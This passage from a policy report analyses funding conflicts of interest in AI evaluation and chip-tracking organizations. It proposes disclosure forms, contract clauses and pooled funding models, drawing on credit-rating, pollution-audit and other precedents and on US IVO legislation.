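A donor can skew a tracker's results by paying for a thorough search of one country but not of its rival. To detect this, an investigator needs records from before the measurement began, such as proposals that a funder rejected or regions that a tracker wanted to search but couldn't afford to. The investigator can also list everything a verification body would need to know and mark what nobody has measured. Some gaps will have innocent causes, such as data centers too small for satellites to detect reliably.

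## Deciding what must be disclosed, and when

Unlike India's rating agencies, AI measurement organizations mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about their clients and funders. Epoch AI itemizes its larger donations, METR describes its terms of access, and SemiAnalysis lists its clients only by type, so an outsider can't easily compare the three. A standard form would help if organizations filled it in early enough and no payer could block it.

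### A form with nine fields

| Field | What the organization states | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Payers and amounts | Who paid, how much and for what | A name without a sum doesn't show how much is at stake |
| Share of income | Each payer's share of the organization's annual income and of the project's cost | The loss of a large payer could threaten the organization or the project |
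| In-kind support | Free model use, hardware and staff time, at list price | Lists of grants leave it out |
| Ownership | Who owns the data or test | The owner may decide who can repeat the measurement |
| Early access | Who can see questions, answers or results before publication | A developer can prepare for a test it has seen |
| Control over release | Any right to approve, redact or delay, even if unused | The possibility of a veto can affect a draft |
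| Investments and jobs | Relevant holdings of the organization, its project staff and its main funders, and the staff's recent or prospective jobs | People can gain from a result without receiving a payment |
| Other clients | Paying customers in the same industry, and what they bought | A rater may want to keep its customers happy |
| Upstream sources | Who supplied the underlying data, and on what terms | Two estimates may rest on the same interested source |

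The form asks for both shares because a payer that matters little to the organization may still be funding a whole project.

An organization with nothing to disclose should say so in writing, since an empty field might only mean that nobody checked. USAID's *Sample Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) required outside evaluators to sign a statement whether or not they had a conflict. According to MINT Research, when someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid AVERI for an audit, Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. An audit should include that information on its first page.

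METR already discloses whether a developer cooperated with an assessment. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each assessment "Partnership" or "No company involvement." Of 15 assessments dated from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships, and the other three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. The labels don't include the value of any free tokens the developers provided.

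The field for other clients should include what those clients bought, because some sales can bias a ranking even when everyone acts in good faith. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) simulated two firms that each sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o played one firm's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the other's. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each firm's answers to 10,000 instructions, then had both firms compare the copies' responses to 805 new requests. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that same copy only 39% of the time.

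Neither simulated firm had leaked its test or tried to help a client. Human experts might disagree less than these two AI models did, but the experiment shows why a reader should know whether a rater also sells training data. Bansal and Maini suggest that firms that do both publish a "Financial Incentive Statement."

Who supplies the information behind a score can also affect the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and they scored considerably higher than the six for which the researchers gathered the information themselves. More open companies may have been more willing to submit reports, but a reader comparing two scores would still want to know who supplied the information.

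### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The closest thing to an industry standard is *AEF-1*, which Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum released it in December 2025 with a checklist for evaluators. *AEF-1* is designed for tests of AI systems, so it would need changes to cover chip counts or market forecasts.

In some respects, *AEF-1* requires more than disclosure. It bars the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator's organization or finances. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, it also requires people to withdraw from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own equity in the company. Withdrawal is better than disclosure here because readers don't have to guess how much the shares influenced the evaluation.

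The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings, and any other significant business with frontier AI companies. It also calls for openness about the evaluator's access and the broader terms of the work. These two items correspond to the form's fields on early access and control over release.

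Bak-Coleman found a serious gap in the standard's question about jobs, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. One member of METR's team for the October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was still "No," although Bak-Coleman's cited source for the talks is METR's own disclosure section. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI when they contributed to a report that covered the company, and this was not in the report's checklist. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

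A four-year period would suit the form's field on jobs. Talks about a possible job are harder to publish, because a researcher may not want colleagues to know about them. The researcher could tell a compliance officer privately and withdraw, and the form could then record that one unnamed person had done so.

Stakes that a company's competitors hold in its assessor also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still owns its stake, *AEF-1* would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not automatically bar the work. Disclosure is probably enough for a small stake, but a large one would give a company a financial interest in the firm examining its main rival.

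The forum's members have an interest in how strict the standard is. Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators know which rules are workable, so they should help write them, but a verification body shouldn't let them make the final decision.

### What evaluation reports disclose in practice

Before *AEF-1*, evaluation reports rarely mentioned payment. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard summary of who performed an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, published from 2023 to early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

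| Information | Reports with none | Reports with some | Comprehensive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evaluators were chosen and paid | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Access and resources | 13 | 7 | 0 |

Only three reports gave any information about selection and pay, and all three came from AI developers. The seven by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute gave none. Independence was these groups' main selling point, but their reports contained almost nothing about it. These scores measure what a report discloses, not how its authors behaved, and METR has since become much more open.

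Staufer and colleagues reviewed 25 earlier papers on AI evaluation, and only 11 recommended disclosing how evaluators are chosen or paid.

The Transparency Index shows how to disclose a change of job. A note on its first page explains that Kevin Klyman joined Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025. The team had finished all the scores by then, he took no further part, and a named colleague reviewed his contributions. The note doesn't include the date when he and Google began discussing the job, which may have been while he was still working on the scores. The reviewer was also on the team, so a skeptic might want an outsider to repeat the check.

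The makers of a commercial benchmark can also be candid about its weaknesses. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on office work, created by three employees of the software company Iterate.ai. They published the procedure but kept the 128 tasks secret. They acknowledge that they ran each system only once and had no human scores for comparison.

They also explain how hosting affected the results. The same model scored 26.12 through one hosting company and 62.25 through another. Later checks found that the first company accepted too few images per request and the second cut off long answers. They withheld the name of a third host, whose terms prohibit benchmarking, and noted that outsiders can't reproduce that result. This is more detail about method than most benchmark papers offer, but a reader would still need to know whether Iterate.ai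 does business with the makers or hosts of the systems it ranked.

### FrontierMath's form, as of November 2024

Epoch AI could have published a short disclosure form with FrontierMath on November 8, 2024. The version below uses facts that became public later and marks those still missing.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Payers and amounts | Nat Friedman paid for the pilot, and OpenAI for the full set of 300 problems (amounts still not public) |
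| Share of income | OpenAI's share of Epoch AI's income and of the project's cost (still not public) |
| In-kind support | OpenAI provided technical expertise (value not public) |
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all the problems |
| Early access | OpenAI may see the problems and solutions, and has agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI is preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI will not receive. No other developer has access. |
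| Control over release | Epoch AI may publish any model's score. It needs OpenAI's permission to share the problems or to disclose OpenAI's role. |
| Investments and jobs | Any AI or chip shares Epoch AI then held; its main donor's principal funders own part of Anthropic (staff holdings and job talks not public) |
| Other clients | Any work begun by then for Anthropic or the British government |
| Upstream sources | More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many without knowing of OpenAI's role |

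The entries on ownership and early access would have mattered most. With them, anyone reading about o3's 25.2% score six weeks later could have seen that OpenAI owned the test and had many of the answers. Journalists could then have asked for a result on the withheld problems before repeating the score, though the disclosure would not have shown that the score was wrong.

OpenAI's payments may have been a large share of Epoch AI's income. Itemized donations account for only about 57% of what Epoch AI appears to have raised in 2024, so OpenAI could have provided up to 43%. Its share was probably lower, because some of the rest came from small donors and other clients, but even 20% would have made OpenAI an important source of income.

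### When to publish the form

Contributors should receive the form before they sign anything, an opportunity many of FrontierMath's mathematicians did not have. An early version could omit the final sums, but it should list the payer, the owner, and who will see the work.

Readers need the form no later than the first result. News coverage is heaviest at launch, and many people who see the first headline will never see a correction. Publishing the form with the result also protects the organization, because a tie it discloses itself is unlikely to cause a scandal. If a contractor reveals the tie two months later, the organization can appear to have hidden it.

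The organization should then update the form whenever an answer changes. A new payer, an investment by a measured company, wider access to the test or a job offer should each require an update before the next result appears. For example, Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI would have made any form Scale published the week before badly out of date. Old versions should stay online with their dates, because a reader judging a 2024 score needs to know what ties existed then.

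### A contract that allows disclosure

Epoch AI could not have published the form above on time, because OpenAI had not yet given permission. A rule that requires the payer's consent for disclosure fails when readers need it most, because a payer whose involvement would make people doubt the result has a reason to refuse or delay. Readers also can't tell a project with no conflict from one whose payer refused to allow disclosure.

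*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* takes up the same problem for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The 2026 paper lists independence and conflicts of interest among four subjects that an agreement between evaluator and developer should cover. It warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's credibility. For disclosure, a clause like this would avoid the problem:

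> The measurement organization may disclose at any time, without the payer's consent, who the payer is, what it paid or provided, who owns or has seen the data or test, and what rights the payer has under this contract. No other term limits this right, and the organization may not waive it. The payer may require the organization to withhold test content, trade secrets or information that would create a security risk. The organization may state that it withheld something, describe it in general terms, and say whether a finding depends on it.

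Without the ban on waivers, a large client could demand a waiver as a condition of the deal. The right in the last sentence is similar to one METR had in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so the clause requires only a general description of what was redacted.

A payer can still be allowed to correct mistakes. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a sensible arrangement for its assessments of AI systems. The applicant may correct facts but does not control the ratings or conclusions, and the fee does not depend on a favorable result. The assessors also finalize their scoring rules before they see the system's answers, so neither side can adjust the rules to suit the outcome.

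### Small payments and legitimate secrets

Some disclosure threshold for payments is reasonable, since publishing every $50 donation would invade donors' privacy and give readers no useful information. But a fixed dollar amount works poorly across organizations of different sizes. Epoch AI's $30,000 threshold for paid work is 0.6% of its 2025 spending, but it would be 10% of the budget of a group that spent $300,000. A client could also stay below the threshold by splitting $75,000 into three equal contracts.

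A better rule would require an organization to disclose payments of any size from any company or government whose AI systems, chips or data centers it measures. It would have to disclose other payers only once their payments over twelve months, including those from related companies, reached 1% of its income. Some measured companies' payments would be trivial, but listing them would take only a few lines.

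An organization can keep its test questions secret and still fully disclose its funding, because it can reveal who has seen the answers without publishing them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default. Its exceptions, as the British AI Security Institute summarizes them, include test data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, neither of which would justify hiding who paid.

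Clients' identities are harder to disclose. A hedge fund may not want competitors to know which chip company it is researching, and a government may not want a rival to learn what it has asked about. In such cases, the public form could give the type of client, a range for the payment and the general subject, such as "a national government, 5–10% of income, unpublished work on chip supply." The organization would give the client's name only to the verification body.

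Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for reports by independent verification organizations, the licensed outside assessors that several US laws and bills provide for. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings and record, while the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. A system like this could work for disclosing conflicts of interest, although a state accused on the basis of a measurement might reasonably ask to see more than the public version.

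Confidential disclosure also makes it easier to change an answer later. To avoid suspicion, an organization could publish a cryptographic hash of the full form on the day of filing. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and almost any change to the document produces a different code. Years later, the verification body could recompute the code to confirm that the form was the original. The organization should add a long random number to the form before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could guess a client's name by computing the codes for likely candidates. This method proves only that the form is unchanged, so the body would still have to check some answers against contracts and bank records.

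### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment with jars of coins. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate how much money was in each jar. The estimators saw the jars briefly from a distance, while their advisers could study them up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the estimators with advisers in the second group learned that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

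| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made estimators more skeptical, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice instead of $3, but advisers had raised the advice by $4. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because the warning made exaggeration seem fairer. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found similar effects when people estimated house prices.

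An evaluator who had carefully disclosed a company's support might likewise feel freer to soften a criticism. But the coin-jar advisers had no reputation to lose, and later experiments suggest that this matters. *Disclosing Conflicts of Interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2010) found that experience and reputation largely removed the harmful effect of disclosure. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish advisers. AI benchmarks are more like these later experiments, since rivals can often repeat a test and embarrass whoever got it wrong. An estimate of a country's hidden chips is closer to the original experiment, because hardly anyone else can check it.

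Readers don't reliably adjust by the right amount when a conflict is disclosed. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomized trial covering nearly 1,500 manuscripts, found that showing authors' disclosures to a medical journal's reviewers made no significant difference to their ratings. By contrast, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors trusted hypothetical drug trials less when industry had funded them, and penalized rigorous trials about as much as weak ones.

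A disclosure form is most useful when readers can use its answers to check a result. Readers who knew only that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath would have had to guess how far to discount o3's score, but if they had also known which solutions OpenAI had seen, they could have asked for the model's score on the other problems.

Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict of interest. The coin-jar advisers could not refuse theirs, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have one, and more of them avoided it when they knew the person they were advising would be told. Measurement organizations can usually change the terms or turn down the money until they sign, so they should draft the public disclosure during negotiations.

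## Separating those who pay from those who measure

A company that discloses what it pays an evaluator can still hire a more agreeable one next year. Removing that power requires changing who chooses the evaluator, who sets the fee and where the money comes from. Other industries have tried each of these changes, with mixed success, and several proposals would apply their methods to AI.

### Credit ratings and the issuer-pays model

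Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other securities by how likely investors are to get their money back. Most use the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of the security chooses and pays the rater. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks obtained top grades this way for securities built from risky home loans. If one agency refused to give a security the highest grade, AAA, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on the grades until the housing market collapsed.

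A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, hear their preliminary opinions, and hire the one it liked best. Investors never saw the opinions it had rejected. This would have inflated grades even if every agency had been honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30% chance of mistakenly judging a risky security to be AAA, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

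1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.66

so a bank that asks all three will get its AAA about two times in three. Agencies that lost business to more generous rivals also had a reason to relax their standards, which would make such mistakes more common.

Later rules still let issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required banks to pay agencies upfront, so an agency could earn a fee even if the bank disliked its opinion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not adopt it.

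AI developers choose their evaluators in much the same way, although some evaluators, such as METR, charge them nothing.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best evidence that a different arrangement can produce more honest results. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

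Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
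- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

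The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to learn how accurate ordinary audits were.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
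| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Auditors still misreported some readings under the new system, recording far more just below the limit than the back-checks found.

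About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

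Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Central payment does little good if plants can still pick a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants could still decide whether to rehire them.

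There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When the bonus began at the start of the year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group relative to the other group. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, since something else could have changed for those plants at the same time.

### Which parts would work for AI

The fixed fee would be the easiest part to copy. An evaluator that wins work by charging too little has to run fewer tests or put less effort into drawing out what a model can do. A fee that covers the full cost of the work removes this excuse but doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will do the work.

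Back-checks would also work for tests of AI models, provided that the developer keeps the tested version available and the second team uses the same settings. But evaluators perform far fewer assessments than pollution auditors, so checking 20% of their assessments would do little to deter them. If an evaluator softened all five of its reports in a year, there would be a 33% chance that nobody checked any of them (0.8<sup>5</sup>). A second team should probably repeat every assessment that could show a company or country to be violating an agreement.

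Random assignment is harder because only a few groups can examine an advanced model for, say, biological risks, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment. If only two evaluators qualify, the company knows it will get one of them, and each evaluator knows it will probably be assigned to the company again. Assignment would still prevent the company from rejecting whichever evaluator had been tougher.

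Paying a bonus for accurate measurement requires a second measurement that everyone trusts more than the first. Engineering colleges could provide one for smokestack emissions, but nobody can provide one for a country's hidden chips.

The researchers raised the money for the experiment's central pool themselves, so the results don't show whether a pool financed by the audited industry would work as well. Plants also had reason to take the reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. More accurate measurements of AI might not change a company's behavior if no one would act on them.

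### A mandatory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for AI in November 2026. It concerns licensed outside assessors, or independent verification organizations (IVOs). The money would move in four steps:

1. A law would require AI companies to pay in advance into a pooled fund. Fees would follow a sliding scale and reflect the expected number and difficulty of assessments.
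2. A separate administrator would divide the money among assessments, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and its own costs. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block spending from the reserve.
3. Evaluators would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms would set aside inadequate plans before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.
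4. The administrator would pay at milestones, such as the delivery of evidence, without seeing the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

The plan therefore includes two of Gujarat's changes, assignment and central payment, and weaker versions of the other two. An oversight body would review a random sample of each evaluator's work, and the results would affect future assignments. The fund would pay for repeat tests only in response to documented risks or problems with the evidence. Reviewing records can reveal a poor method, but repeating the test is more likely to catch a misleading result. The plan could fix this weakness by setting aside part of the reserve for repeating randomly chosen tests.

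The plan's weak point is the administrator. Every evaluator would depend on it for work, and a government friendly to the AI industry could appoint leaders who preferred lenient evaluators. Those leaders could identify lenient evaluators without seeing confidential findings, because the plan provides for a public statement of each result. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring companies from the administrator's governance. This would help, but companies could still lobby whoever made the appointments.

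The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, is the main model for collecting money from an industry to fund its oversight. Congress created it in 2002 after major accounting scandals. The law requires public companies and broker-dealers to pay its fees, even if they would prefer to avoid the oversight, and the SEC approves its budget.

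The board's fees pay for the oversight of auditors rather than for audits, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the board's example does not show that assigning auditors would work. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The board has also had trouble with staff moving to a firm it inspects. In 2018, US prosecutors charged former board employees and KPMG partners over the leak of confidential inspection plans to KPMG, which had hired some of the people involved.

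Drug regulation has a similar limit. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs, and they can't choose a different regulator. But they usually still pay for the clinical trials that the agency reviews. To go further than drug regulation does, a pooled fund for AI would have to pay for the tests themselves.

### A voluntary fund

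A fund could start sooner if companies joined voluntarily. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates that this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lower figure is twice what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period so that none worked with the same company for too long.

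The clothing industry has a similar system. Brands that sign the International Accord pay fees on a sliding scale to support factory safety programs, but other brands don't have to pay. An AI company could likewise refuse to join, or leave after a harsh assessment. If five companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the fund a fifth of its income. That risk could discourage the nonprofit's managers from choosing a strict assessor.

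The payment formula also has a loophole. A developer that rents its chips generally records the rent as an operating cost, not capital spending, so it could train one of the world's largest models and owe very little. A contribution based on all AI development spending, however a company accounts for it, would be fairer.

### Public money and the Health Effects Institute

Governments could instead pay for benchmarks and tests directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long done this for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and the institute runs it on images they haven't seen and publishes the results. It charges them nothing, so it doesn't depend on them for income. Developers can still decline to take part, and the government can change the program's priorities or cut its budget.

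Public funding is less reassuring when a government is a party to an agreement. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, reduces a similar problem by taking joint funding from two sides, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors.

The institute's best-known success came after industry groups challenged two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. It arranged for outside scientists to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Car makers had helped fund the institute, so they would have found it hard to dismiss the reanalysis as the work of their opponents.

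But the reanalysis took about three years, whereas an evaluator may have only weeks to test a model before release. The institute would also lose its main protection if either sponsor withdrew, because it would then rely on the other. Joint funding therefore seems better suited to long-running work, such as counting chips or maintaining a benchmark, than to urgent assessments of a single model.

### Endowments and limits on donors

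Funders have less influence over an organization if they can't take their money back. Meta applied this principle to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, and a separate group of trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early.

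But the trust spends its money, so the board needs more. Meta periodically decides whether to add funds, as it did in 2026. Meta's influence is weakest just after a payment and grows as the balance falls.

An endowment avoids this by spending only its investment returns, but it has to be much larger. If an organization spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $125 million to support a budget of $5 million, roughly what Epoch AI spent in 2025. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 would produce only about $900,000 a year. The managers would also have to avoid AI and chip shares, which rules out most broad stock market funds.

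Limiting each donor's share is easier to arrange, but it can leave an organization with very little money. Epoch AI's itemized donors other than Coefficient Giving have given about $2.2 million in total. If no donor could supply more than half of its donations, Coefficient Giving could only have matched that amount. Epoch AI would then have received about $4.4 million in itemized donations since 2022 instead of $50 million, and might not have been able to build its data center tracker.

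A limit on the share of funding from any one donor makes more sense as a target to approach gradually as an organization recruits new donors. The limit should also count donors with a shared interest together. For example, replacing half of Coefficient Giving's money with gifts from Anthropic's founders would make Epoch AI's donor list look more varied, but it wouldn't make Epoch AI much more independent of Anthropic.

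### What US laws require

The US laws and bills of 2026 mostly keep the issuer-pays model while banning its crudest abuses.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, lets organizations apply to the state to be designated as IVOs. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates," but the payment can't depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The IVO must remain free of the company's control and report each year any funding changes that bear on its independence. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

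Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed on July 6, which made it the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The developers write these frameworks themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak plan.

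Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. It requires the auditor's report to list conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. But the developer may redact the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

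A ban on paying for a good result is worth having, but it covers only the current contract. An auditor can still expect to lose next year's work if this year's report is harsh. Assigning the auditor and paying it from a common fund would address this directly, but neither California nor Illinois has adopted these measures.

Connecticut passed a law in May that creates a pilot program, described by Kalkar and colleagues. The state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a good reason to take part, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them, so the state would need to keep them from seeking out the most lenient IVO.

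The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the strongest independence rules of the four. It would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their sources of funding. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, though the threat might still seem remote because inadequate safeguards may not become obvious until something goes wrong.

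Developers would still choose and hire the IVOs that assess them. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an IVO for continuing assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. The bill would also override state audit requirements such as Illinois's.

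The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor wanted a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

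### AVERI's position and its donors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that Miles Brundage runs, wants every leading AI developer to undergo outside audits. It favors standard terms that would keep companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and it is open to other ways of paying for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage co-wrote, describes four levels of assurance, and the highest is meant to be strong enough for international agreements.

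AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026. Its donors included Coefficient Giving and Fathom, a policy group that wants more IVOs and campaigns for IVO laws. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI products and could benefit if audits became a normal condition of coverage. AVERI also accepted donations from non-executive employees of AI developers, which METR now refuses.

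These interests matter most for AVERI's advice on how much auditing the law should require. They give AVERI no obvious reason to be lenient with a particular company. Donations from developers' employees could give it one, especially if it conducts more audits itself, so AVERI should publish how much of its income comes from these employees and which companies they work for.

### Trackers have no client to charge

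Nearly all of these laws and proposals apply to assessors of AI companies or their systems. A developer can be made to pay for an audit because it needs one to satisfy the law or reassure customers. A tracker that counts chips in several countries has no such client, since the owner of an undeclared data center won't pay anyone to find it.

A public chip count is also what economists call a public good. One person's use of it doesn't reduce what others can use, and people can use it whether or not they helped pay for it. Each government or company therefore has a reason to let others pay. A tracker that publishes everything for free usually needs donors. It can sell its data instead, as SemiAnalysis does, but then the public can't check most of it.

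The amounts are small compared with the industry's spending. The 0.05% contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would raise $5 million from every $10 billion of capital spending, enough to cover Epoch AI's 2025 budget. The mandatory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose includes grants for shared evaluation methods, and lawmakers could extend those grants to trackers. A treaty's members could also pay directly.

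Grants to trackers would need different rules from payments for audits. An administrator can assign an evaluator to a company, but a tracker needs years of stable funding to build its records. It would be better to give long grants to at least two trackers and have an independent committee decide on renewals, much as the Health Effects Institute separates its sponsors from its reviewers. The committee should also publish which countries and types of facility the grants cover, so that no payer can leave out its own country or facilities unnoticed.

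Back-checks would also need to change, because remeasuring a random fifth of a tracker's listed data centers would catch false entries but not missing ones. A second team could instead search the same territory without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the first team finds 80 large data centers, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's sites. If the searches are independent, the second team has also found about 60% of all the large data centers in the territory, so the total is about 100. The two teams together have found 92, so about eight are missing from both lists.

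That estimate would probably be too low if a country were hiding data centers, because sites disguised well enough to fool one team would tend to fool the other. The teams should therefore use different sources where they can, such as satellite images for one and electricity records for the other.

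## Deciding how much weight a verification body can give a finding

Changing who pays for AI measurements would take years, so a new verification body would have to start with what existing organizations publish. How independent a finding needs to be depends on what the body plans to do with it. The body could reasonably use a tracker's estimate to decide what to ask a government, even if it would never accept the same estimate as proof of cheating.

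### Three uses of outside evidence

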